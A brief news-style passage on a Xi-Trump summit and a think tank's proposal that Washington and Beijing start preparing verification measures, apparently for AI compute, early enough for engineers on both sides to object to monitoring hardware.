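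The Xi-Trump summit ended with a promise to meet again in China within two months, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to start preparing verification measures with Beijing. Chinese engineers could then object to a tap or a meter while it was still easy to change.
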